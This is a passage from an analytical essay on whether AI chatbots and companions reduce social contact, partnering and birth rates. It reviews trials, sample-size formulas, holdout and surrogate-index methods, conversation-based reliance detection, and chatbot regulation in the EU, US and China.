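A law could apply the same rule to every company. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires safeguards for companion chatbots. Shi and colleagues object that it deals with single interactions, and they say it should clearly cover general assistants such as ChatGPT. A law on cumulative effects would need a measure of harm that a regulator could check and a company could not easily game, and no such measure exists yet.

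### Do changed objectives work?

There is good evidence that developers can change what a model writes. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced undesired responses by 65% to 80%. One target was emotional reliance, which Search Engine Journal describes as an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. On test cases involving emotional reliance, the share of answers that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 50% to 97%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

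OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* explains that the company chose difficult test cases because they were likely to produce bad answers, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. They also measure only what the model wrote, and nobody checked whether the people who received better answers went on to phone anyone.

A chatbot that gets people to message someone may do more for them than one that provides the company itself. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing a sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. But the researchers gave those students a willing partner,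 which is much more help than a chatbot's suggestion to message someone.

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students with an AI app designed for wellbeing became less lonely over a semester than a control group and gained more of a sense of belonging. The standardised effects were small (0.03 and 0.04, with p-values of 0.038 and 0.030), and because the study tested several outcomes, either result could be due to chance. The comparison also can't show whether the app's design mattered, because the control group wasn't given an ordinary chatbot instead.

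In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people assigned to emotional conversations ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those assigned to talk about politics. This gives developers a reason not to steer users towards emotional topics, although the difference is small.

None of these studies tested the change that matters most here, which is training an assistant to send users towards other people. A company could give some users an assistant trained this way, give others the same assistant with its usual training, and compare how often each group saw friends or went on dates.

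### Would it violate people's autonomy?

Many people would object to such an assistant even if it worked. Someone who asks for help with a lonely evening has not asked for advice on marriage. If the company has a target for couples or births, it is using that person and their plans to meet a public quota. Knox and colleagues describe autonomy as the capacity to set and pursue one's own ends, and a hidden push towards parenthood would interfere with that capacity. Kirk and colleagues note that people accept advice more readily from those they feel close to, so the push would work best on the most attached users. It could also seriously harm someone who is trying to leave a bad marriage.

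The opposing argument is that no objective is neutral. A chatbot trained on approval already influences how people spend their evenings, and a company that ignores this effect has still chosen it. On this view, critics of a pro-family chatbot are wrong to compare it with an assistant that has no influence, because nobody offers one.

The second argument is right that present systems have effects, but that isn't enough to establish its conclusion. A company that finds its product is keeping people apart can try to remove that effect without trying to push them together. The formula can reflect this difference if H counts only contact that people lose because of the product and gives no bonus for marriages or births beyond those that would have happened without it. But what would have happened without the product is not always good. If a chatbot helps a sixteen-year-old avoid a pregnancy she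 doesn't want, a simple count of lost births would record that as harm.

### Helping people get what they say they want

A middle position is that AI should support the relationships and children that people say they want. A 31-year-old woman might tell her assistant that she hopes to find a partner and have two children. If she then spent every evening for a month in romantic roleplay, the assistant could remind her of this goal, and she could tell it to drop the subject. It would never raise the subject with a man who wanted neither. This fits Anderson and colleagues' proposal that an assistant should explain any pushback in terms of the user's own goals. Since many people have fewer children than they want, this approach might also raise births without encouraging anyone to want more.

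The position works well while people's wishes are stable. When they change, the assistant has to decide which wishes to serve, and each simple rule has a flaw:

- Serving the original wishes can trap people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. An assistant loyal to his first ambition would keep him writing. One loyal to what a woman wanted at 22 might go on urging her towards a third child at 38.
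- Serving the final wishes permits almost any influence. If parents are usually glad that they had children, and childless people are usually glad of their freedom, an assistant could push someone either way and point to a satisfied user.

The same paper proposes a stricter test called unambiguous desirability. A system may act only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would like the result at least as much as the result of doing nothing. This rules out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it often rules out every other action too.

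The test favours whichever situation the developer treats as the result of doing nothing. The previous section described a woman who came to prefer an evening with a chatbot to one with friends. If doing nothing means leaving her with the chatbot, a reminder to see her friends fails the test, because her later self would rather stay in. But if it means she never had the chatbot, then giving her one fails, because her earlier self would rather have seen her friends.

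Developers could reduce the problem by randomly giving people different versions of the product, as well as asking about their aims before and after they use it. They could then see whether one version changes what users want from life. If women given a warm companion were more likely to stop wanting a partner than women given a plain assistant, developers would have good reason to distrust the change, although they still couldn't tell which women had changed their minds for other reasons.

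An assistant of this kind would also have limited power over collective harm. It could support a woman's wish to meet someone, but it couldn't bring out the men who are at home with their own AI companions. If births fell because fewer people wanted children, the assistant would do nothing to raise the birth rate, and a government that wanted more births would have to make its case openly to the public.

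## What measurement would detect such a harm?

A randomised trial would need about 198,000 women in each of two groups to detect a 3% fall in births within a year, and about 1.8 million in each to detect a 1% fall. No published trial of chatbots is close to that size, so researchers will have to look for earlier signs, such as less time with other people, and later use birth records to check whether those signs predicted fewer births.

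### How many people a trial needs

The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the yearly chance of giving birth in the comparison group and p₂ is the chance among women who use the AI product. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If p₁ is 8%, a 3% fall makes p₂ 7.76%, and

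n = 7.85 × (0.0736 + 0.0716) ÷ 0.0024² ≈ 198,000

The number is so large because births vary by chance. Among 198,000 women, a 3% fall means about 475 fewer births, while chance alone often produces a gap of 170 births between two groups of that size. The formula squares the difference between p₁ and p₂, so detecting an effect a third as large requires about nine times as many women.

Earlier outcomes need fewer people, partly because they are more common.

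| Outcome | Change to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Time with other people | 0.05 standard deviations | 6,300 |
| Single person finds a partner within a year | 20% to 19.4% | 69,000 |
| Woman gives birth within a year | 8% to 7.76% | 198,000 |
| Woman gives birth within a year | 8% to 7.92% | 1.8 million |

These figures apply only if everyone complies with the trial. If only a quarter of the women offered a product take it up, a 3% effect on users becomes a 0.75% effect on the group, and the trial needs 3.2 million women in each group. A longer trial needs fewer women. With full compliance, counting births over five years would reduce the number needed in each group from 198,000 to roughly 40,000, provided that the effect was at full strength from the first year. That is unlikely if AI reduces births by keeping couples from forming.

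A trial that assigns individuals also misses any harm that reaches people through their friends. To include it, researchers can assign whole towns, but people in one town share the same rents, employers and customs, so 5,000 women in a single town provide less information than 5,000 scattered across the country. The number of women needed rises to

n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of women in each town and ρ is the share of the variation in births that lies between towns. Suppose that m is 5,000 and ρ is 0.001, which would mean that a town's yearly birth rate typically differs from the average by about 0.9 percentage points. The bracket is then 6, and the trial needs 1.2 million women in about 240 towns per group. Larger towns hardly help. Even with unlimited women in each one, the trial would still need 198 towns per group.

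Old birth records help much more. If past births predicted 90% of the lasting differences between towns, about 60 towns per group would be enough. Few countries could run even a trial of that size, but it is far more realistic than one with 240.

### Holdouts inside a product

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users whom a company keeps on an old version of its product while everyone else gets the new one. Companies use holdouts to measure slow effects, but seldom run them for long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of what 26 experts from online platforms and universities agreed on at a workshop, reports that platforms typically run an experiment for three days to three months, and that at least seven have tested a single feature for longer.

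The experts thought that effects rarely change direction over time. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But some exceptions resemble the harm feared from AI. Facebook gave one group of users a feed with fewer safeguards against clickbait and other poor content. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted trashy and tabloid-style videos, viewing was down by 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.

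Effects can also grow over time without changing direction. In a test of advertising on Pandora, an internet radio service, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. A two-week trial of a chatbot might therefore show the correct direction of an effect but badly underestimate its size.

All these outcomes are commercial. Facebook's two-year comparison could have shown whether clickbait reduced the time people spent with friends, if someone had surveyed both groups about it. A company that already keeps a holdout for its chatbot could ask the people in it once a year how often they see others and whether they live with a partner. Random assignment would make their answers far more informative than those from a survey of heavy and light users.

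A holdout compares two versions of a product, though, so it can't show what life would be like without AI. Companies also keep updating the new version, as Sigerson and colleagues point out, so a difference after two years may have many causes. People in the holdout can use a rival's chatbot. A holdout also wouldn't detect tipping, nor would any other trial that assigns individuals.

### Rollouts and withdrawals

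A company could detect some of these group effects by releasing a feature first in randomly chosen cities. The choice must be random because a company would otherwise start where customers are rich and numerous, which was the main fault of the iPhone study. Researchers also need many years of data from before the launch. Dowd warns that when this period is short and birth rates are flat, almost any two places look like a good match.

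Chatbots rarely arrive city by city, since anyone with a browser can open one, so sudden withdrawals may be more useful to study than staggered launches. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of China's main AI services, were removing the custom chatbots that users had created, shortly before new national rules took effect. Researchers could compare how time with friends, marriages and eventually births changed in cities where many people had used such chatbots as companions and in cities where few had.

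The withdrawal has its own problems as a natural experiment. It happened nationwide at once, so no region can serve as an untouched comparison. Former users may have moved to other apps, and the new rules changed those apps at the same time. Even if marriages rose slightly faster in the cities with the most former users, something else about those cities could be the cause.

An age limit on AI companions would not show whether they affect whom people marry. Comparing people born just before and just after a cut-off works when the cut-off separates them permanently, because the two groups are otherwise nearly identical. Dowd's example is a shingles vaccine that was available only to people born after a certain date. But a girl who is a month too young for an AI boyfriend will be old enough next month, and a month's difference in access is far too small to affect her choice of husband.

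### Registers and surveys

In the Nordic countries, a personal number connects each resident's records of births, marriages and addresses. If users agreed, a company could tell a statistical office which of them were in its holdout, and the office could count births in both groups and send back only the totals. The count wouldn't rely on memory or questionnaires, and it would still include people who stopped using the product. Registers can also identify classmates and colleagues, so researchers could check whether people who don't use AI marry less often when many people around them do.

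Registers contain less information about relationships before people share an address. They don't record friendships or first dates, and they can't distinguish a birth that a couple wanted from one they didn't. If registers were linked to usage data without random assignment, it would be hard to separate the effects of chatbots from those of the loneliness that leads people to use them. Even a randomised trial that included all of Denmark's women in their twenties and thirties, fewer than a million people, could detect a 3% fall in births within a year but not a 1% fall.

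Surveys can fill some of the gaps. Since 2003, the American Time Use Survey has collected time diaries that record who people were with during most activities, but its estimates for individual age groups are imprecise. If 500 people in their early twenties completed a diary in a given year, and their time with friends had a standard deviation of 120 minutes, the margin of error for their average would be about 11 minutes (1.96 × 120 ÷ √500). That is over a fifth of this age group's recent average of 49 minutes. Analysts would need to pool several years of diaries to detect a modest change, and they would also need a way to separate chatbot use from other screen time.

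The Generations and Gender Survey, which runs mainly in European countries, asks adults about partners, births and plans for children, and in many countries interviews the same people again some years later. These repeat interviews can show whether people who planned to marry or have a child did so. The survey can also show that fewer couples are forming, but it would need a few extra questions on AI companions, asked before people find a partner, to show whether AI users account for the change.

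### Friends who stop together

Deactivation experiments will probably become more important as AI spreads. Zhao and colleagues point out that people who have never used AI will become harder to recruit, so researchers will have to take it away from people who already use it. They planned their own trial, the two-week break from AI assistants, to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations. The effect on loneliness was 0.10, and a simple comparison would need about 1,570 people in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably.

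Researchers could repeat the trial with groups of friends. In some groups nobody would stop using AI, in others one person would, and in the rest everyone would. Comparing the last two kinds of group would show how much of the lost contact comes from other people's use. With groups of five whose members' answers are moderately alike (ρ = 0.2), detecting an effect of 0.10 would take about 2,800 people, or 565 groups, in each arm. The study would be large but affordable compared with a trial of births.

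A study in which groups of friends give up AI together would still miss some effects. Friends who agree to this may be unusually close, and they would know what the researchers were looking for. Few people would give up AI for the years it takes to find a partner and have a child. A group of five may also be too small to change the habits of a whole school or town.

### Predicting births from earlier outcomes

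None of the practical designs runs long enough to measure an effect on births ten years later. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method economists use for this kind of problem, which combines several early measurements, called surrogate outcomes, into a single prediction of a later outcome. The method needs two data sets. The first comes from a trial and records who received the treatment and what happened soon afterwards. The second records both early and late outcomes, but not who received the treatment.

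Imagine a year-long trial in which some single 25-year-olds get an AI companion. At the end, they spend two hours a week less with other people than the comparison group does, and 19% of them have a partner instead of 20%. A separate study has followed an older generation from age 26 to 36. Among otherwise similar people in that study, each extra weekly hour with others at 26 went with 0.004 more children by 36, and having a partner went with 0.5 more. The predicted effect of the companion is

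(−2 × 0.004) + (−0.01 × 0.5) = −0.013 children per person

or 13 fewer children for every 1,000 users by the age of 36. In general, the surrogate index is the expected number of children given a person's early outcomes S and background X,

index = E[children | S, X]

and the predicted effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the comparison group.

The prediction is correct only if three assumptions hold. The two groups in the trial must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The early outcomes must predict births in the same way in both sets of data. The treatment must affect births only through the early outcomes in the index, an assumption statisticians call surrogacy.

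Surrogacy is the assumption most likely to fail here. Suppose AI companions also make people less keen to have children, including those who do find a partner, and that this reduces births by another 0.01 children per person. The true loss is then 0.023, but the index still gives 0.013 because it includes only hours and partners. Researchers could add people's wishes for children to the index, but AI companions might also affect births in ways they had not thought of. Athey and colleagues show that researchers cannot detect this failure from the two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the births.

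The older generation may also be a poor guide. A couple who met at 26 in 2010 had no chatbot to turn to after an argument, which may have made them more likely to have children together. Another problem is that outgoing people spend more time with others and may also want larger families, so part of the 0.004 per hour may reflect their personality rather than the hours. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden causes of this kind make the index overestimate the long-term effect and can even give the estimate the wrong sign.

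The method has worked well in easier cases. Athey and colleagues tested it on a Californian job-training programme by hiding the long-term results from one site and predicting them with data from three others. Using six quarters of employment, earnings and benefit records, they came close to the programme's real effect over 36 quarters. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index based on more than a month of data matched the effect on revenue over 18 months. These cases are easier because early employment is closely related to later employment, and early revenue is part of the 18-month total, whereas time with friends is much less closely related to births.

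Sigerson and colleagues give more reasons for caution, based on industry experience. The simplest predictions do badly in cases such as rare, one-off events and radically new products, and a birth affected by AI is a rare, one-off event involving a radically new product. They also note that a permanent change to a product keeps affecting people after the trial ends, which breaks the usual surrogacy assumption. When the prediction comes from observational data, the margin of error can look far too small because it doesn't account for hidden causes.

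Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of indices that have already predicted long-term results. For births, this would mean starting a few large holdouts now, linking them to registers and checking the predictions in the late 2030s. Until then, an index is most useful for ruling out large effects. If a product doesn't change contact, couples or people's wishes, a large effect on births would be hard to explain.

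### Which signs should move first

If AI reduces births by displacing human contact, contact should fall first and births much later. The timings below are rough judgements, counted from when a group starts using AI heavily.

| When it should move | Indicator | Existing source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks to months | Time with friends; number of people seen | American Time Use Survey | Few diaries per age group |
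| Months to a year | First dates; requests for help from friends | Occasional polls | No long, consistent series |
| One to three years | Single people who find a partner; couples who separate | Generations and Gender Survey | Long gaps between interviews |
| One to five years | Wish for marriage and children | Generations and Gender Survey | Wishes may change for many reasons |
| Two to six years | Couples who move in together or marry | Population registers, marriage records | Many couples never marry |
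| Three to ten years | First births by mother's age | Birth records | Delay looks like decline |
| Fifteen years or more | Children per woman by her forties | Birth records | Too late to guide any product |

The second row is the largest gap. The number of first dates that single people go on each year should change long before the number of marriages does, but it is much harder to find than the number of people who use a dating app. Asking a short question every year, with the same wording, in an existing national survey would be cheap and would start the data series before AI use becomes nearly universal.

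A single survey figure is a poor substitute for repeated measurements over time. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people. That is alarming if they meant it literally, but a fourteen-year-old may give that answer after a bad day at school. Nobody asked the same question about games or messaging in 2020, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

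National averages can't show whether AI caused a change, even over long periods. If time with friends fell by 5% between 2026 and 2029, AI would be only one of many possible causes. Each indicator is more informative when researchers can compare people with different exposure to AI, and most informative when that exposure was random.

### What result would count against the concern?

Before collecting data, researchers should state which results would count against the concern and how precise those results must be. A study that finds no significant effect may be too small to detect one. With 1,000 single people in each group, for example, the margin of error for the difference in the share who find a partner is about 3.5 percentage points. Even if the study found no difference, the true effect could still be a fall from 20% to 17%, which would be very serious.

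Two tests would be reasonable, with thresholds that others may want to move:

- Whole groups of friends give up AI assistants and companions for at least six months. If the 95% confidence interval rules out a gain in time with others of 0.05 standard deviations or more, displacement is too small to matter much. This takes at least 6,300 people in each arm, and more because friends resemble each other.
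- Single adults in a randomised holdout report each year whether they have a partner. If the interval rules out a relative fall of 5% in the yearly chance of finding one, from 20% to 19%, the route through couples is weak. This takes about 25,000 people in each group.

The first test might show that people see less of their friends, while the second shows that they still find partners as often as before. AI would then be a problem for friendship but not, by this route, for births. If both tests found nothing, a defender of the concern could still argue that AI changes what people want, or that its effects appear only when whole towns change. Either argument would be worth considering only if it came with a way to test it.

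The same discipline should apply to positive results. A researcher who tests twelve indicators in five age groups will find about three "significant" effects by chance. Naming one main outcome in advance avoids this.

### What conversations can reveal

Companies already have users' conversations, which they could study without a survey. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, tested whether language models could find signs of unhealthy reliance in such conversations. They analysed 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out histories that were purely role-play. Annotators marked every message that showed one of 14 behaviours, such as letting the AI judge an emotional question or telling it that nobody else could meet the user's needs.

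At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63% of the histories, but in only about 10% of users' messages. Five people's histories contained 61% of the marked messages. The annotators found signs of actual harm, mostly negative emotions and dependency, in 12 of the 114 histories. Some of the behaviours are rather mild. For instance, asking a chatbot to tell a story about its life as a spy counted as treating it as a genuine companion.

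Three openly available language models then searched for the same behaviours. For 12 of the 14, at least one set-up met the researchers' standard for satisfactory detection. The two exceptions were users saying they had no need to talk to other people and users returning compulsively, which are the behaviours closest to displacement. The models detected no cases of either, but there were only five cases of the first and one of the second.

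The successes may not carry over to a real product. Nguyen and colleagues tested with four ordinary messages for every message that showed the behaviour, but some behaviours were hundreds of times rarer in the full data. In that test, a hypothetical detector that finds 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 3% of other messages would be correct in 88% of its alarms. But claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs appeared in 16 of the 12,726 messages in the full data. There, the same detector would raise about 14 correct alarms and 381 false ones, so fewer than 4% would be correct. Nguyen and colleagues warn that nobody has yet measured what share of alarms is correct under real conditions.

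Even a perfect detector could detect only what people type. If a woman asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken instead of ringing her mother, the log contains only the question. Nguyen and colleagues accept that displacement can go undetected unless users mention it. Also, for half of the 63 people whose histories had usable dates, the history covered about two and a half hours or less, which is too short to show a friendship fading.

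Conversation data also have no comparison group. If 2% of users say they have stopped seeing friends, some of them would have stopped anyway, and other users may have started seeing friends again because of the chatbot's advice. Only data on the lives of both users and non-users can show the chatbot's effect. A detector could help researchers choose whom to survey, or identify which model behaviours are associated with a loss of contact in a holdout experiment.

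Measuring this harm would reduce people's privacy. To find slow changes, a company would have to keep and analyse years of their most intimate conversations, and could use the results to keep them talking. The company could also mistake helpful use for dependence, and a warning may do no good to someone whose chatbot was helping him through a divorce.

### Who can measure, and who must

AI companies can randomly assign users to different versions of their products and see how people use them, while statistical offices record who marries and has children. Neither can measure AI's effect on births without the other's data, and the main laws that apply to chatbots do little to link their data.

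| Law | In force | Duties closest to the concern |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 2023 for the largest platforms | Yearly risk assessments; data for approved researchers |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Assessment of "systemic" risks from the most capable models |
| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | Reminders that the companion is not human; a response to talk of suicide |
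| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Similar safeguards, with breaks for minors; yearly reports from July 2027 |
| China's rules on human-like AI | July 2026 | Reminders after two hours; action against dependence |

None of the five requires a company to measure whether its users form couples, have children or take part in social life.

The Digital Services Act is the most useful law for researchers. Once the European Commission designates a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, its provider must assess the risks it creates, including risks to people's mental wellbeing. Approved researchers can request internal data to study those risks. The law also lists respect for family life among the rights a platform might infringe, but it does not require platforms to count marriages. These rules apply to a chatbot only if the Commission has designated it or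 a part of it, such as its search function.

Access to data also does not give researchers the power to run an experiment. An approved researcher could obtain records showing that heavy users of a chatbot became less active in the evenings, but could not make the company keep a random group of users on an older version. The most informative long-term holdout in Sigerson and colleagues' review, Facebook's test of its safeguards against clickbait, is known partly from an internal company document in a public archive.

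The EU AI Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include harm to society as a whole, so a slow effect on social life could in principle qualify. But the code of practice on systemic risk concentrates on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Act also bans some manipulative techniques, but the ban would be hard to apply to a chatbot that is simply pleasant company.

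American state law deals mainly with emergencies. A commentary on Just Security describes it as centred on child protection and suicide prevention, and argues that emotional dependence should count as a risk at every age. In California, companies will report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how often they referred users to crisis services. They would not have to report that users had gradually stopped seeing their friends.

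China's rules come closest to the subject. They require companies to step in when users show signs of dependence, and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports a ban on AI partners for minors. An earlier draft also barred designs meant to replace real-world social interaction, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). But these rules govern product design and don't require anyone to check whether people's social lives improve. Xinhua notes that they also exclude AI for work, study and customer service. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people used AI mostly for such practical tasks, and still saw others more when they stopped using it.

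Lawmakers could close much of the gap without restricting any product. They could require the largest AI services to keep a small random holdout for several years, ask the people in it about their social lives, and let a statistical office link those who agree to birth and marriage records. The office would publish the totals regardless of the result. A 1% holdout at a service with 100 million users would contain a million people, enough to detect a small change in how many of them find a partner, but not a 1% change in births within a year.
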